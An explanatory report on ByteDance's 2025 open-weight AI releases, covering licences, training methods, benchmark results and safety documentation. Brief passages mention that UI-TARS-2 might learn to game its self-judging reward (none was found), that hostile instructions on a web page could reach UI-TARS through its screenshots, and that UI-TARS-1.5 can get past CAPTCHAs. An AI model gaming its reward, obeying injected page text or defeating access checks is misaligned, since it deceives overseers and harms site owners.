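# ByteDance's open-weight releases: UI-TARS, BAGEL, Seed-Coder and Seed-OSS

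## What ByteDance released in 2025, and on what terms

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company, founded in Beijing in 2012, that owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. In 2025 it released several of its AI models for anyone to download and run, along with the code for Coze, its platform for building AI agents. It kept its flagship models on its own servers.

The downloadable models came from Seed, a division that ByteDance says was established in 2023. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance unleashes open-source model to challenge AI systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud* that Seed oversees the company's AI research and its work on large language models. Seed also builds ByteDance's closed models, which the company markets as Doubao, the name it also uses for its chatbot. ByteDance sells access to these models through its cloud business, Volcano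 Engine. A developer who wants a Doubao model in a product sends text to ByteDance's servers and pays by the token, a unit of model input and output that is often part of a word. The model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay on ByteDance's servers.

Before 2025, this paid service and ByteDance's own apps were the only ways to use its main language models. Its researchers had released smaller work for free, such as the fast image generator SDXL-Lightning in early 2024, but ByteDance had no downloadable counterpart to Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models.

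### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. ByteDance and most of the press call the company's 2025 models "open-source", a term that does not distinguish between several things a developer can release or withhold separately.

With the weights and some code for running them, a user can operate the model and train it further. The release may not include the code that produced the model or the data it learned from. Without the data, outsiders cannot rebuild the model, and it is hard for them to check whether benchmark questions were in its training data. Being able to download the weights also does not by itself give anyone permission to sell a product built on them, which depends on the licence. An open-weight model resembles a compiled program without its source code in that users cannot inspect what went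 into it, but weights are much easier to modify than a compiled program.

Seed-OSS, the general-purpose language model that ByteDance released in August 2025, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The initiative, which approves open-source software licences, published the definition in October 2024. The definition requires a developer to provide the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. The standard is fairly lenient, since the developer does not have to release the data itself.

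### The releases

ByteDance's main releases of 2025 ran from January to August. In the sizes, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Date (2025) | Release | Sizes | Licence | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | UI-TARS, which operates computers and phones | 2B, 7B, 72B | Apache 2.0 | Weights, paper, code for running it | ByteDance's own training data, training code |
| 16 April | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its successor | 7B | Apache 2.0 | Weights, code for running it | The larger UI-TARS-1.5, training data |
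| May | Seed-Coder, for programming | 8B | MIT | Weights, paper on how ByteDance selected the data | Training data |
| May | BAGEL, which reads, makes and edits images | 14B, of which 7B active at a time | Apache 2.0 | Weights, paper, code for training and running it | Training data |
| July | Coze Studio and Coze Loop, for building and testing agents | No model | Apache 2.0 | Source code | Models, some features of the paid service |
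| 20 August | Seed-OSS, a general language model | 36B | Apache 2.0 | Weights, code for running it | Training data, training code, technical paper |

UI-TARS is a GUI agent, a model that takes a screenshot as input and then clicks, types or scrolls. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe making it by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-VL further, on about 50 billion tokens. Its model card, *UI-TARS-2B-SFT*, is the download page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. There ByteDance lists seven files, including compressed copies for weaker machines, and recommends the 7B and 72B versions that had an extra stage of training on corrected mistakes.

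Part of the UI-TARS training data is public, because Qin and colleagues used existing datasets and named them. The rest came from screenshots that ByteDance collected and recordings of tasks that its annotators carried out on PCs. ByteDance did not release that part or disclose its size. The table of data statistics has asterisks in place of the counts of ByteDance's own screen elements and recorded tasks, although it gives their averages, such as 14.9 steps per task.

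ByteDance offered only the 7B version of UI-TARS-1.5, the April successor, for download. Researchers could write in to ask for early access to the stronger version (ByteDance, 2025). Nearly all the benchmark results on the model's repository page are for the stronger version, so a casual reader could easily overestimate the downloadable one. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the stronger version scored 42.5 and the 7B version scored 27.5.

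Seed-Coder comes in three main versions. The base model has been through only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. ByteDance then trained an instruct version to follow requests and a reasoning version to work through harder problems. In the *Seed-Coder-8B-Base* model card, ByteDance describes the family as "transparent", meaning that it explains how it chose code from GitHub and the web. The card gives those two kinds of source and a total of 6 trillion tokens, but it doesn't list any datasets.

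BAGEL is built partly from other developers' work. Its model card, ByteDance's *BAGEL*, credits a language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, an image encoder called SigLIP and a component of the image generator FLUX. ByteDance also published BAGEL's training scripts, which makes it the most open model in the table, but kept the training data private, as it did for the others.

Seed-OSS, a general-purpose language model with 36 billion parameters, is the release closest in kind to the closed Doubao models. ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 512,000 tokens, or about 1,600 pages according to VentureBeat's *TikTok parent company ByteDance releases new open source Seed-OSS-36B model*. ByteDance released three variants on 20 August, according to the model card, *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025). The company's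 news page, *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025), followed a day later.

One of the three models is an instruct model, and the other two are base models. The base models differ only in that ByteDance included synthetic instruction data (practice requests and answers written by a model) in the pretraining of one and left it out of the other. ByteDance says such data may interfere with research on the later stages of training. Researchers who want to study how a model learns to follow instructions can therefore start from one that hasn't been trained on this data. ByteDance released this version for them even though it scores lower than the other on most of its benchmarks.

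About the data themselves ByteDance disclosed very little. The European Open Source AI Index's *Seed-OSS* entry, part of an academic database that records what AI developers actually publish, has no data source for either the base or the instruct model. Its compilers found only code for running Seed-OSS, and no paper or datasheet. The index was last updated in March 2026, some seven months after the release, so the gap was more than a launch-week delay. (The entry misdates the release itself by a year.)

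The chip maker NVIDIA, which offers Seed-OSS on its own cloud, gives a little more detail about the training data. NVIDIA's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct* (2025) lists the sources as public internet data, data purchased from vendors and data generated in-house, with a cutoff of July 2024. These categories are too broad to show whether a particular book, website or test was included, or whether the "in-house" data contained the output of Doubao models.

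### What the licences permit

ByteDance released Seed-Coder under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, free of charge, use, copy, change, share and sell the material, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The developer gives no warranty.

Apache 2.0 allows all of this too, but it places a few more duties on people who pass the material on. They must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. It does not give them the right to use the developer's trademarks.

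The difference that matters most to companies concerns patents. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes to the work also grants its users a free licence to any of their patents that the contribution would necessarily infringe. A user who sues, alleging that the work infringes a patent, loses that licence. The MIT licence does not mention patents. If ByteDance held a patent on a technique used in both Seed-OSS and Seed-Coder, a company that built a product on Seed-OSS would have express permission to use the technique, while one that built on Seed-Coder would have to argue that permission to use the software implied permission to use the patent. That argument might well succeed, but corporate lawyers prefer not to rely on it. Neither company would have any protection against patents that belong to someone other than ByteDance.

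Both licences predate the practice of publishing model weights, and it is still unsettled whether copyright protects weights. In practice, developers treat the licences as a promise that the publisher will not object to their using the weights.

Neither licence lists forbidden uses. Their terms were more permissive than those of Meta's Llama licence, which came with an acceptable-use policy and a special clause for very large companies.

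ByteDance can license only its own work, so the terms of any borrowed components matter too. BAGEL's three borrowed components are all under Apache 2.0, as BAGEL is. UI-TARS-72B, the largest UI-TARS model, descends from the 72B version of Qwen2-VL, which Alibaba released under its own licence. That licence requires businesses with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission. *Training for Computer Use*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the UI-TARS weights as free for commercial and noncommercial use under Apache 2.0, which is accurate for ByteDance's own terms. Few users will ever meet Alibaba's condition, but those that might would do well to check before relying on the Apache label. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a mirror of ByteDance's model card, *UI-TARS-1.5 Model*, and a software catalogue entry, Voxel51's *ByteDance-Seed/UI-TARS-1.5-7B*, both list Apache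 2.0.

Terms can also depend on where a user gets the model. Anyone who tries Seed-OSS on NVIDIA's cloud must accept NVIDIA's trial terms and its community model licence, while only Apache 2.0 applies to the same weights downloaded from Hugging Face.

### The Coze code

In Coze, an AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses other tools to do so. In July 2025, ByteDance published the code for the two main parts of Coze, which had been a hosted service that people used through a browser.

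Users build agents in Coze Studio by connecting blocks on a canvas. One block might send a question to a language model, while others search uploaded documents, run code or choose between two branches. With little or no programming, a small company could build an assistant that looks up a customer's question in the company's manuals, drafts a reply and passes anything about refunds to a person. Other software can call the finished agent.

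Developers use Coze Loop to check whether an agent works. They can try out different prompts, run the agent against a set of test cases and score the answers. Once the agent is in use, Loop records each step it takes, so a developer can trace a bad reply back to its cause, such as a document search that returned the wrong page.

Studio is built on Eino, a framework in the programming language Go that ByteDance had already published separately. Eino gives programmers one way to connect to models from different suppliers, so they can switch models without rebuilding the whole agent. It also lets them chain model calls with other operations.

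Neither Coze package contains any model weights. After installing Studio, the user has to connect it to a model, either with a key to a paid service (Volcano Engine's or a competitor's) or by running an open-weight model locally. On the hosted service, ByteDance supplies the models, runs the servers and manages the accounts. People who install the code themselves keep their data on their own machines and maintain the software. They don't get some features, such as custom voices, that ByteDance reserves for paying customers.

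### Safety documentation

For the first UI-TARS, ByteDance published no safety tests and no warning about misuse. The paper by Qin and colleagues has no section on either subject, and the model cards for the smallest and largest versions don't mention them (ByteDance's 2B page and ByteDance's *UI-TARS-72B-SFT*). The model does have one relevant action, "CallUser", which hands control back to the person at moments such as a login. Qin and colleagues did not report how reliably the model uses it. In the OSWorld test, they counted a call to the user as a verdict that the task was infeasible.

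Three months later, ByteDance warned in its list of limitations for UI-TARS-1.5 that the model could get past "authentication challenges like CAPTCHA", the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out, and that people might misuse it for unauthorised access. It added that "extensive internal safety evaluations are underway". By then the 7B weights were already available, and nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. ByteDance gave no results from the evaluations on that page and did not make clear whether the 7B model can also get past CAPTCHAs or only the larger one can. Another copy of the page, *UI-TARS*, carries the same CAPTCHA warning.

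The model cards for Seed-Coder and BAGEL include no safety tests, usage limits or misuse warnings. The omission is more noticeable with BAGEL, because a model that edits photographs on request can be misused in some obvious ways.

Coze's risks are those of ordinary software. In the Coze Studio repository, ByteDance advises anyone planning to deploy it on the public internet to assess the risks first, including open account registration and workflows that run Python code.

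Seed-OSS is the only one of these models with a safety score on its model card, 75.6 on AIR-Bench. This is presumably the AIR-Bench that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, with categories taken from government regulations and company policies. The score is hard to interpret because ByteDance gave no AIR-Bench score for the other models in its comparison, including its own closed model, and did not explain how it ran the test or which kinds of harmful request Seed-OSS failed to refuse.

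NVIDIA adds that the developers filtered the training data, fine-tuned the model for safety and regularly carried out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. NVIDIA doesn't report any findings from that testing. It probably based its wording on a separate model-card file that ByteDance's page links to. I give only moderate weight to NVIDIA's version because it contains at least one clear copying error. NVIDIA lists Seed-OSS's score on a set of graduate-level science questions as 80.7, but ByteDance's table gives that score to the closed Seed1.6-Thinking and 71.4 to Seed-OSS.

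## UI-TARS and BAGEL: how they work and how they performed

UI-TARS and BAGEL both build on Alibaba's open Qwen weights. UI-TARS starts from Qwen2-VL, which reads text and images, and BAGEL starts from Qwen2.5, which reads only text. For the later UI-TARS-1.5-7B, sample code from Qin and colleagues sets the model type to "qwen25vl", which suggests that it uses the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba therefore deserves part of the credit for any good score, and ByteDance's own contribution is clearest in comparisons with other models built on the same Qwen weights.

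### From screenshot to click

Most earlier GUI agents were frameworks, in which a developer surrounded a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o with prompts and helper programs. GPT-4o might decide that the next step was to press "Save", but it was poor at locating things on a screen, so a second model had to find the button. On ScreenSpot, which tests this skill, GPT-4o scored 18.3 alone and 81.4 with a specialised model called UGround. Frameworks are quick to build because a developer can improve each part separately, but they tend to fail on unfamiliar tasks because they depend on someone having foreseen how a task will go.

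UI-TARS is what Qin and colleagues call a native agent, meaning that a single model takes a screenshot as input and outputs the action. It uses only the image, not the page's underlying code. The 7B version scored 89.5 on ScreenSpot without help from another model. Training data for this design is hard to get, because the model needs recordings of whole tasks, with the screens, decisions and clicks together, and few existed.

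One example task in the UI-TARS paper is to install the autoDocstring extension in the code editor VS Code. UI-TARS receives the request and a screenshot of the editor. It writes a short thought, perhaps that it should open the Extensions panel, and then an action, here a click with two coordinates. The coordinates are relative to the size of the screen, so a point halfway across and a tenth of the way down is pixel (960, 108) on a 1920 by 1080 display. A small program outside the model carries out the click and takes a new screenshot, which now shows the panel. UI-TARS then writes another thought and clicks on the search box, and the loop continues until it issues the action "Finished". To save space, the model keeps only the five most recent screenshots, along with the text of all its earlier thoughts and actions.

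### How ByteDance trained UI-TARS

Screens are harder to read than photographs because an icon may be only ten pixels wide and a page may hold hundreds of elements. ByteDance collected screenshots along with the type, position and text of each element. It used them to train the model to describe a button or a whole screen, answer questions about a screen, and work out what changed between two consecutive screenshots.

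The model also needed a common set of actions. ByteDance merged a click on a PC and a tap on a phone into one action, so that practice on one device would carry over to the other, and added a few extras such as the right-click and the phone's "back" button. The carry-over mattered because about 145,000 of the public recordings came from phones, 6,400 from the web and none from desktop programs. ByteDance's annotators had to record the desktop tasks themselves.

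These recordings show what people did but not why, so ByteDance first had another model write a thought for each step after being shown the correct action. A thought written to fit a known answer may be a mere rationalisation, so ByteDance also had an early version of UI-TARS propose several thoughts and actions without seeing the answer, and kept the thoughts that led to the right action. About 6 million illustrated software tutorials supplied general knowledge of how programs work.

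In the last part of the training, UI-TARS learned from its own mistakes. It attempted tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs, and annotators marked where it went wrong, what it should have done, and how to recover from the mistake. If the model closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, the next step should be to reopen the page. ByteDance then applied Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of a wrong action and its correction. It raises the probability of the correction relative to that of the mistake, with both measured against the model from before this stage. This raised the 72B model's score on the OSWorld benchmark from 18.8 to 22.7, but the 7B model's only from 17.7 to 18.7.

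The written thoughts did not always help. When the 7B model had a single try at each step, thinking first made it slightly worse on three benchmarks that resembled its training data, but considerably better on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks unlike that data. The most likely explanation is that learned patterns are enough in familiar apps, where writing a thought adds another opportunity for error.

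### The OSWorld results

OSWorld has 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. Each task begins from a prepared state, and when the agent stops, a script checks the outcome, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right values. The score is the percentage of tasks completed.

With a limit of 15 steps per task, UI-TARS-72B scored 22.7 and Anthropic's Claude scored 14.9. With a limit of 50, UI-TARS scored 24.6 and Claude 22.0. The extra steps cut UI-TARS's lead from about 29 tasks to about 10, so its advantage was mainly that it wasted fewer steps. Even with 50 steps, both agents failed more than three-quarters of the tasks.

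Aguvis-72B is a better test of ByteDance's training because it also builds on the Qwen2-VL family. It scored 10.3, less than half of UI-TARS-72B's score in 15 steps. ByteDance's data and methods probably explain the gap, since the choice of Qwen can't. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the methods.

### UI-TARS-1.5: the announced model and the released one

ByteDance Seed (2025) announced UI-TARS-1.5 as open source and credited its progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. The scores in the announcement are again those of the unreleased version, which ByteDance compares with the 7B model on the repository page:

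| Test | UI-TARS-72B (January) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (released) | UI-TARS-1.5 (not released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.6 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| ScreenSpot Pro (pointing in professional software) | 38.1 | 49.6 | 61.6 |

The released model beat a predecessor ten times its size, but only the unreleased one surpassed OpenAI's computer-using agent, which scored 36.4 on OSWorld.

UI-TARS-1.5 scored 100 in 13 of 14 browser games, but ByteDance Seed set the highest score in each game as 100, so this means only that the model did best in those games, not that it played perfectly. In one of them, Free-the-key, ByteDance later compared its next model with people. The model averaged 0.70 points and the people averaged 5.54.

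There has been one outside check of the OSWorld result. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the research group that made the benchmark, repaired more than 300 reported faults. Some websites had changed or had begun to block automated visitors, and some instructions were ambiguous, such as "fill all blank cells", which might or might not mean every cell in the sheet. The group ran UI-TARS on the repaired test and reported a score of 40.0 in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). It didn't name the version, but the score is so far above 27.5 that it was almost certainly the unreleased UI-TARS-1.5. The result is good support for ByteDance's 42.5, though not an exact replication, because the test had changed. It is weak evidence of how well the model that people can download performs.

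### UI-TARS-2 and reinforcement learning over whole tasks

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (September 2025) describes a later version built on ByteDance's own closed model, Seed1.6, instead of Qwen. Seed1.6 has 230 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time.

The first UI-TARS learned mostly by imitating good steps. UI-TARS-2 was also trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts an entire task, screen by screen, and gets its reward mainly at the end. This makes it hard to tell which of the dozens of actions were good and which were bad. ByteDance used proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to estimate how well the attempt is going at each point. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they turn out better than this estimate and less likely if they turn out worse. It also limits how much a single update can change those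 probabilities.

Training UI-TARS-2 required a way to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. For games, a script read the score. For research questions, a language model compared the agent's answer with a reference. Many ordinary web tasks have no reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged these from the attempt's written history and last five screenshots. A model trained this way may learn to get high scores from the judge without completing the task, but ByteDance's engineers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign of this. On 300 attempts labelled by people, the judge had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, a measure that balances missed successes against false ones. However, it passed failed attempts fairly often. ByteDance says the training still worked because a failed attempt contains many correct steps. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate that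 effect.

UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5 on OSWorld, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9. Reinforcement learning raised its OSWorld score from 43.0. It also raised the AndroidWorld score from 64.6 to 73.3, even though most of the practice tasks were in a web browser. These before-and-after scores don't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model had already been trained on attempts generated by earlier reinforcement-trained versions. Across 15 games from ByteDance's own collection, UI-TARS-2 averaged about 60% of the human score.

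Screen control alone also had limits. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, the model scored 7.0 when it could only click and type, and 29.6 when it could also use a terminal and other software tools.

ByteDance does not appear to have published the weights for UI-TARS-2. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* links to code and a demonstration. A reader asked on the report's Hugging Face page whether the model would be open source, and the question has no reply.

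### OSWorld in late 2026

Agents have since passed all of these scores, as well as human performance on OSWorld, which XLANG Lab estimates at about 72%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results as of 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. A gentic.news catalogue entry, *UI-TARS-2*, lists that model at 53.1%, but it is weaker evidence than the official table.

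Small models have also improved, and they are the fairer comparison for what ByteDance released. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published results, includes three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters that scored between 41.8 and 52.3 in 2026. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.5 on the original test, before it was repaired. The repairs are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so anyone choosing a small computer-use model today has better options.

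XLANG Lab announced a successor to the benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026 on its project page, *OSWorld*. The new version has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The best agent that Steel.dev tracks completes 32.0% of them in full.

OSWorld measures whether an agent finishes its task, so a high score is not evidence that the agent can resist a hostile web page. This is a real concern for UI-TARS because any instructions an attacker put on a page would reach the model in the same screenshot as the buttons it is supposed to press.

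### BAGEL: two sets of weights, one conversation

A common way to make a language model draw is to attach a separate image generator. The language model reads the request and passes the generator a compact summary, usually a small set of numbers. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that the generator never gets whatever the summary leaves out. If a user supplies a portrait and asks for a new background, a summary like "woman in a blue coat" will lose the embroidery on the sleeve.

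BAGEL contains two transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One handles text and the understanding of images, while the other generates images. Both work on a single sequence of tokens. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the two as having separate weights for processing tokens but sharing attention, the operation through which a token draws on information from other tokens. A patch of the unfinished picture can therefore draw on every word of the request and every part of the original photo at every layer, rather than on a summary of them. Each token passes through only one transformer's weights, so only half of BAGEL's parameters are active at a time.

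To make the second transformer, Deng and colleagues copied all of Qwen2.5's trainable parameters and trained the copy to generate. They had tested this design on a smaller 1.5B model against one with a single shared set of weights and one that duplicated only part of each layer. The full copy had the lowest error, and its advantage was largest in generation. They did not repeat the comparison at the full 7B size, so the advantage there is an extrapolation.

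One BAGEL example starts with a photo of a statue and a request to surround it with the national flower of the country that invented sushi. BAGEL encodes the photo twice, using the SigLIP encoder to capture its content and the FLUX component to preserve fine visual detail. The understanding side then generates text identifying the flower as the cherry blossom and specifying that the statue's muscles and folds of clothing should stay as they are. The generation side starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the request, the reasoning text and both encodings of the photo. FLUX's decoder then turns the result into pixels.

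### Did BAGEL's abilities emerge?

Deng and colleagues trained BAGEL on about 5 trillion tokens of text, images, video and web pages, and tested saved copies along the way. For each skill, they noted when the model first reached 85% of its eventual best score. Image understanding reached that level after 0.18 trillion tokens, image generation after 0.68 trillion, and ordinary editing after 2.64 trillion. "Intelligent" editing, which requires knowledge or reasoning as in the statue example, took 3.61 trillion.

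"Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining" calls BAGEL's late skills emerging, meaning absent early in training and present later, and compares the change to a phase transition. The order in which the skills appear is well supported, but the claim that the late ones emerge in this sense is much less secure.

The 85% threshold can't show a sudden change, because any rising curve, however smooth, passes 85% of its own maximum at some point. Understanding unsurprisingly came early, since BAGEL started with a pretrained language model and image encoder.

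Somewhere between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens into BAGEL's training, Deng and colleagues raised the image resolution and changed the data mix. The share of web documents with interleaved text and pictures rose from 5% to 15%, and that of interleaved video data from 10% to 15%. These are the data most likely to teach complicated edits. The score for intelligent editing then climbed from 15 to 45. The new data mix could have caused this increase. Higher resolution alone probably didn't, because it barely affected ordinary editing. A training run with the same mix throughout would help show whether the change in data was responsible.

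Deng and colleagues created their own test, IntelligentBench, which has 350 examples that GPT-4o grades from 0 to 2. Before about 3.5 trillion training tokens, BAGEL tended to return the input picture almost unchanged. Step1X-Edit, a rival editor, often did the same and scored 14.9. A score of 15 may therefore be roughly what GPT-4o gives for an almost unchanged picture, and the test might not detect gradual progress that falls short of a usable edit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a metric can create a false appearance of emergence, but they think this is unlikely here.

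One experiment in the BAGEL paper supports the idea that intelligent editing depends on understanding. Removing the encoder that captures a picture's content hardly affected ordinary editing, but lowered the score for intelligent editing by 16%.

### Benchmarks, and the effect of reasoning first

On image understanding, BAGEL, which also generates images, roughly matched Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's specialist in that task, which has a similar active size. BAGEL scored higher on visual mathematics (73.1 against 68.2 on MathVista) and lower on college-level questions (55.3 against 58.6 on MMMU). On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions, it scored 0.82, or 0.88 when a language model first expanded the prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.82 with expanded prompts. In ordinary image editing, BAGEL came slightly behind Step1X-Edit, at 6.52 against 6.70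 on the English part of GEdit-Bench, and well behind GPT-4o at 7.53.

BAGEL did better on harder requests when it wrote out its reasoning before producing the image:

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| IntelligentBench (complex edits) | 44.9 | 55.3 |
| RISEBench (edits that need reasoning) | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| KRIS-Bench (edits that need knowledge) | 56.21 | 60.18 |
| WISE (pictures that need world knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.70 |

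The improvement is more credible than the emergence claim because it also appears on tests that Deng and colleagues did not design. Its size varies considerably between tests, and the RISEBench score remains very low even after nearly doubling. For new pictures, much of the "reasoning" consists of expanding a short request into a long, detailed prompt, so some of the gain on WISE probably comes from prompt expansion, which also helped on GenEval. Editing requires more reasoning because the model has to work out what should change and what should stay. Even so, GPT-4o scored higher on IntelligentBench, with 78.9, counting only the 318 requests it answered.

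## Seed-Coder and Seed-OSS: how they work and how they performed

ByteDance pretrained Seed-Coder and Seed-OSS from scratch, so unlike UI-TARS and BAGEL, they don't inherit abilities from Qwen. Seed-Coder has 8.2 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3, but not its weights. Seed-Coder's most original feature is how ByteDance chose the code it was trained on.

### Filtering code with rules or with a model

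A model pretrained on broken or pointless code becomes more likely to write such code. GitHub has plenty of both, along with duplicates, settings files and tables of numbers saved as programs. Developers usually remove these with hand-written rules, such as one that drops any file with too high a proportion of digits. For OpenCoder, an earlier open model, developers wrote more than 130 rules and gave them different weights.

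Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Coder*, object that such rules conflict with each other, reflect the tastes of whoever wrote them and take a lot of work to maintain across dozens of programming languages. Even experts disagree about simple cases, such as whether long comments in a file help a model understand what the code is for or just dilute the code with English.

To filter the code used to train Seed-Coder, ByteDance first took a sample of 222,066 files in 21 programming languages. It had DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, score each file from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Running the large model on every file would have been slow and expensive, so ByteDance trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict DeepSeek's scores. ByteDance then ran this smaller model on its whole collection of GitHub code and dropped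 roughly the bottom 10% of files, which left about 1 trillion tokens in 89 languages.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Coder Open-Sourced* (2025) uses two Python scripts to illustrate the advantage of a language model over rules for filtering code. One script shows a picture of Pikachu, the Pokémon character, on an LED display. The picture is written as long rows of numbers, so a rule against too many digits rejects the script, but a language model can recognise that the numbers draw something.

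The other script describes the temperature in words. It is tidy and well commented, so it passes the rules, which count characters and cannot catch mistakes in logic. The script prints "Freezing" only if "temp < 0 and temp > 1". No number is both below 0 and above 1, so that line never runs, and at −5 degrees the script prints nothing. At 15 degrees it prints "Very Cold", but according to its comments, it should print "Cold".

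The Pikachu example is not entirely clear-cut, because Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek in the prompt to give a score of 0 to files with "too many lines of numbers or strings". This is much the same rule as a digit count, written in English. It leaves the model more room for judgement, but people still wrote the standard the model applies.

Zhang and colleagues say that the small scorer also had trouble recognising files that deserved a 0, which are the most important ones to find when filtering out the bottom 10%. On 1,178 test files, its predictions differed from DeepSeek's scores by 0.91 points on average. The average error rises to 1.37 when each score from 0 to 10 is weighted equally, so the scorer did worse on the less common scores.

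Most of the cleaning did not involve a language model, since removing duplicates and files with syntax errors had already cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%. Model scoring of web pages favoured neatly formatted shopping and documentation sites over forums, where programmers often explain how they solved a problem. Zhang and colleagues had to correct for this by hand, and they set separate thresholds for different kinds of site.

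### What the filter contributed

The closest rival to Seed-Coder's base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is similar in size and had further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of code-related data. Seed-Coder was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens in total.

| Test | Seed-Coder-8B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 77.4 | 72.0 |
| HumanEval+ (the same tasks, checked more thoroughly) | 68.3 | 67.1 |
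| MultiPL-E (average over eight languages) | 67.6 | 58.8 |
| CrossCodeEval (completing a line with the help of other files) | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| MultiPL-HumanEval FIM (filling in a missing line) | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| CRUXEval-O (working out what a function returns) | 54.8 | 56.0 |

HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so Seed-Coder's lead there is about nine tasks, and it shrinks to two under the more thorough checks of HumanEval+. The MultiPL-E result is more impressive, since Seed-Coder won in all eight languages except C#. Qwen was better at following what existing code does. Zhang and colleagues attribute Seed-Coder's limited comprehension to a lack of general knowledge and mathematics in its training data.

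These comparisons can't show how much the filter contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways. In one experiment that isolates the filter's effect, Zhang and colleagues pretrained on code that had passed only minimal rules and on code that had also passed the model-based filter, and tracked benchmark scores during training. They report that the filtered data significantly improved coding performance.

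That is good evidence that the filter is better than almost no filter, but not that a model filters better than a full set of hand-written rules, which is the more interesting claim. The closest thing to a test of that claim is the comparison with OpenCoder-8B, whose training data was filtered with 130 such rules. Seed-Coder scored higher on HumanEval (77.4 to 66.5) but lower on MBPP+, another set of Python tasks (69.0 to 70.4). It had also trained on more than twice as many tokens, so even its higher HumanEval score is weak evidence for the filter. ByteDance was satisfied enough with the data pipeline to use it for its closed flagship models.

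### The instruct and reasoning versions

ByteDance made the instruct version by training the base model on about 3 million requests and answers, most of them synthetic. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub projects, the instruct version solved 19.2% when following a fixed sequence of steps, compared with 14.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. When the models chose their own steps, they solved 11.2% and 3.4%, respectively.

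SWE-bench Verified has since become much less useful. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The 2025 scores still help somewhat in comparing models from that time, but small differences in score mean little.

ByteDance built the reasoning version from the base model because the instruct version tended to revert to earlier patterns during reinforcement learning. ByteDance first trained the base model on a few thousand worked solutions, many from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so that it would reason at length before answering. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 attempts, later 32, at each programming problem, and a program ran them against tests. Training made attempts more likely if they did better than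 the group's average and less likely if they did worse. ByteDance left out problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since they provide no training signal under this method, and also dropped those the model solved more than 87.5% of the time.

The practice raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, from 39.0 to 53.6. ByteDance trained on problems from before August 2024 and tested on problems from October 2024 to February 2025, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Qwen3-8B scored higher, at 57.4. The gap came from the easy problems, of which Qwen solved 98.0% and Seed-Coder 87.8%, while the two models were practically equal on medium and hard ones. Dropping easy problems from the practice may have contributed to the gap, but ByteDance did not test this.

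The reasoning version earned a rating of 1553 on the contest site Codeforces, better than about 88% of competitors and close to OpenAI's o1-mini. It scored 146.5 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, above the 137.0 of the far larger DeepSeek-R1 but well short of a bronze medal.

### Seed-OSS: architecture and memory

Seed-OSS is a text-only model with a conventional design. It has 64 layers and uses all of its 36 billion parameters for every token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of its main competitors, uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, so it needs about a twelfth of the computation.

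The weights alone of a 36-billion-parameter model take up 72 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, which just fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, they take up 18 GB and fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card, with some loss of accuracy.

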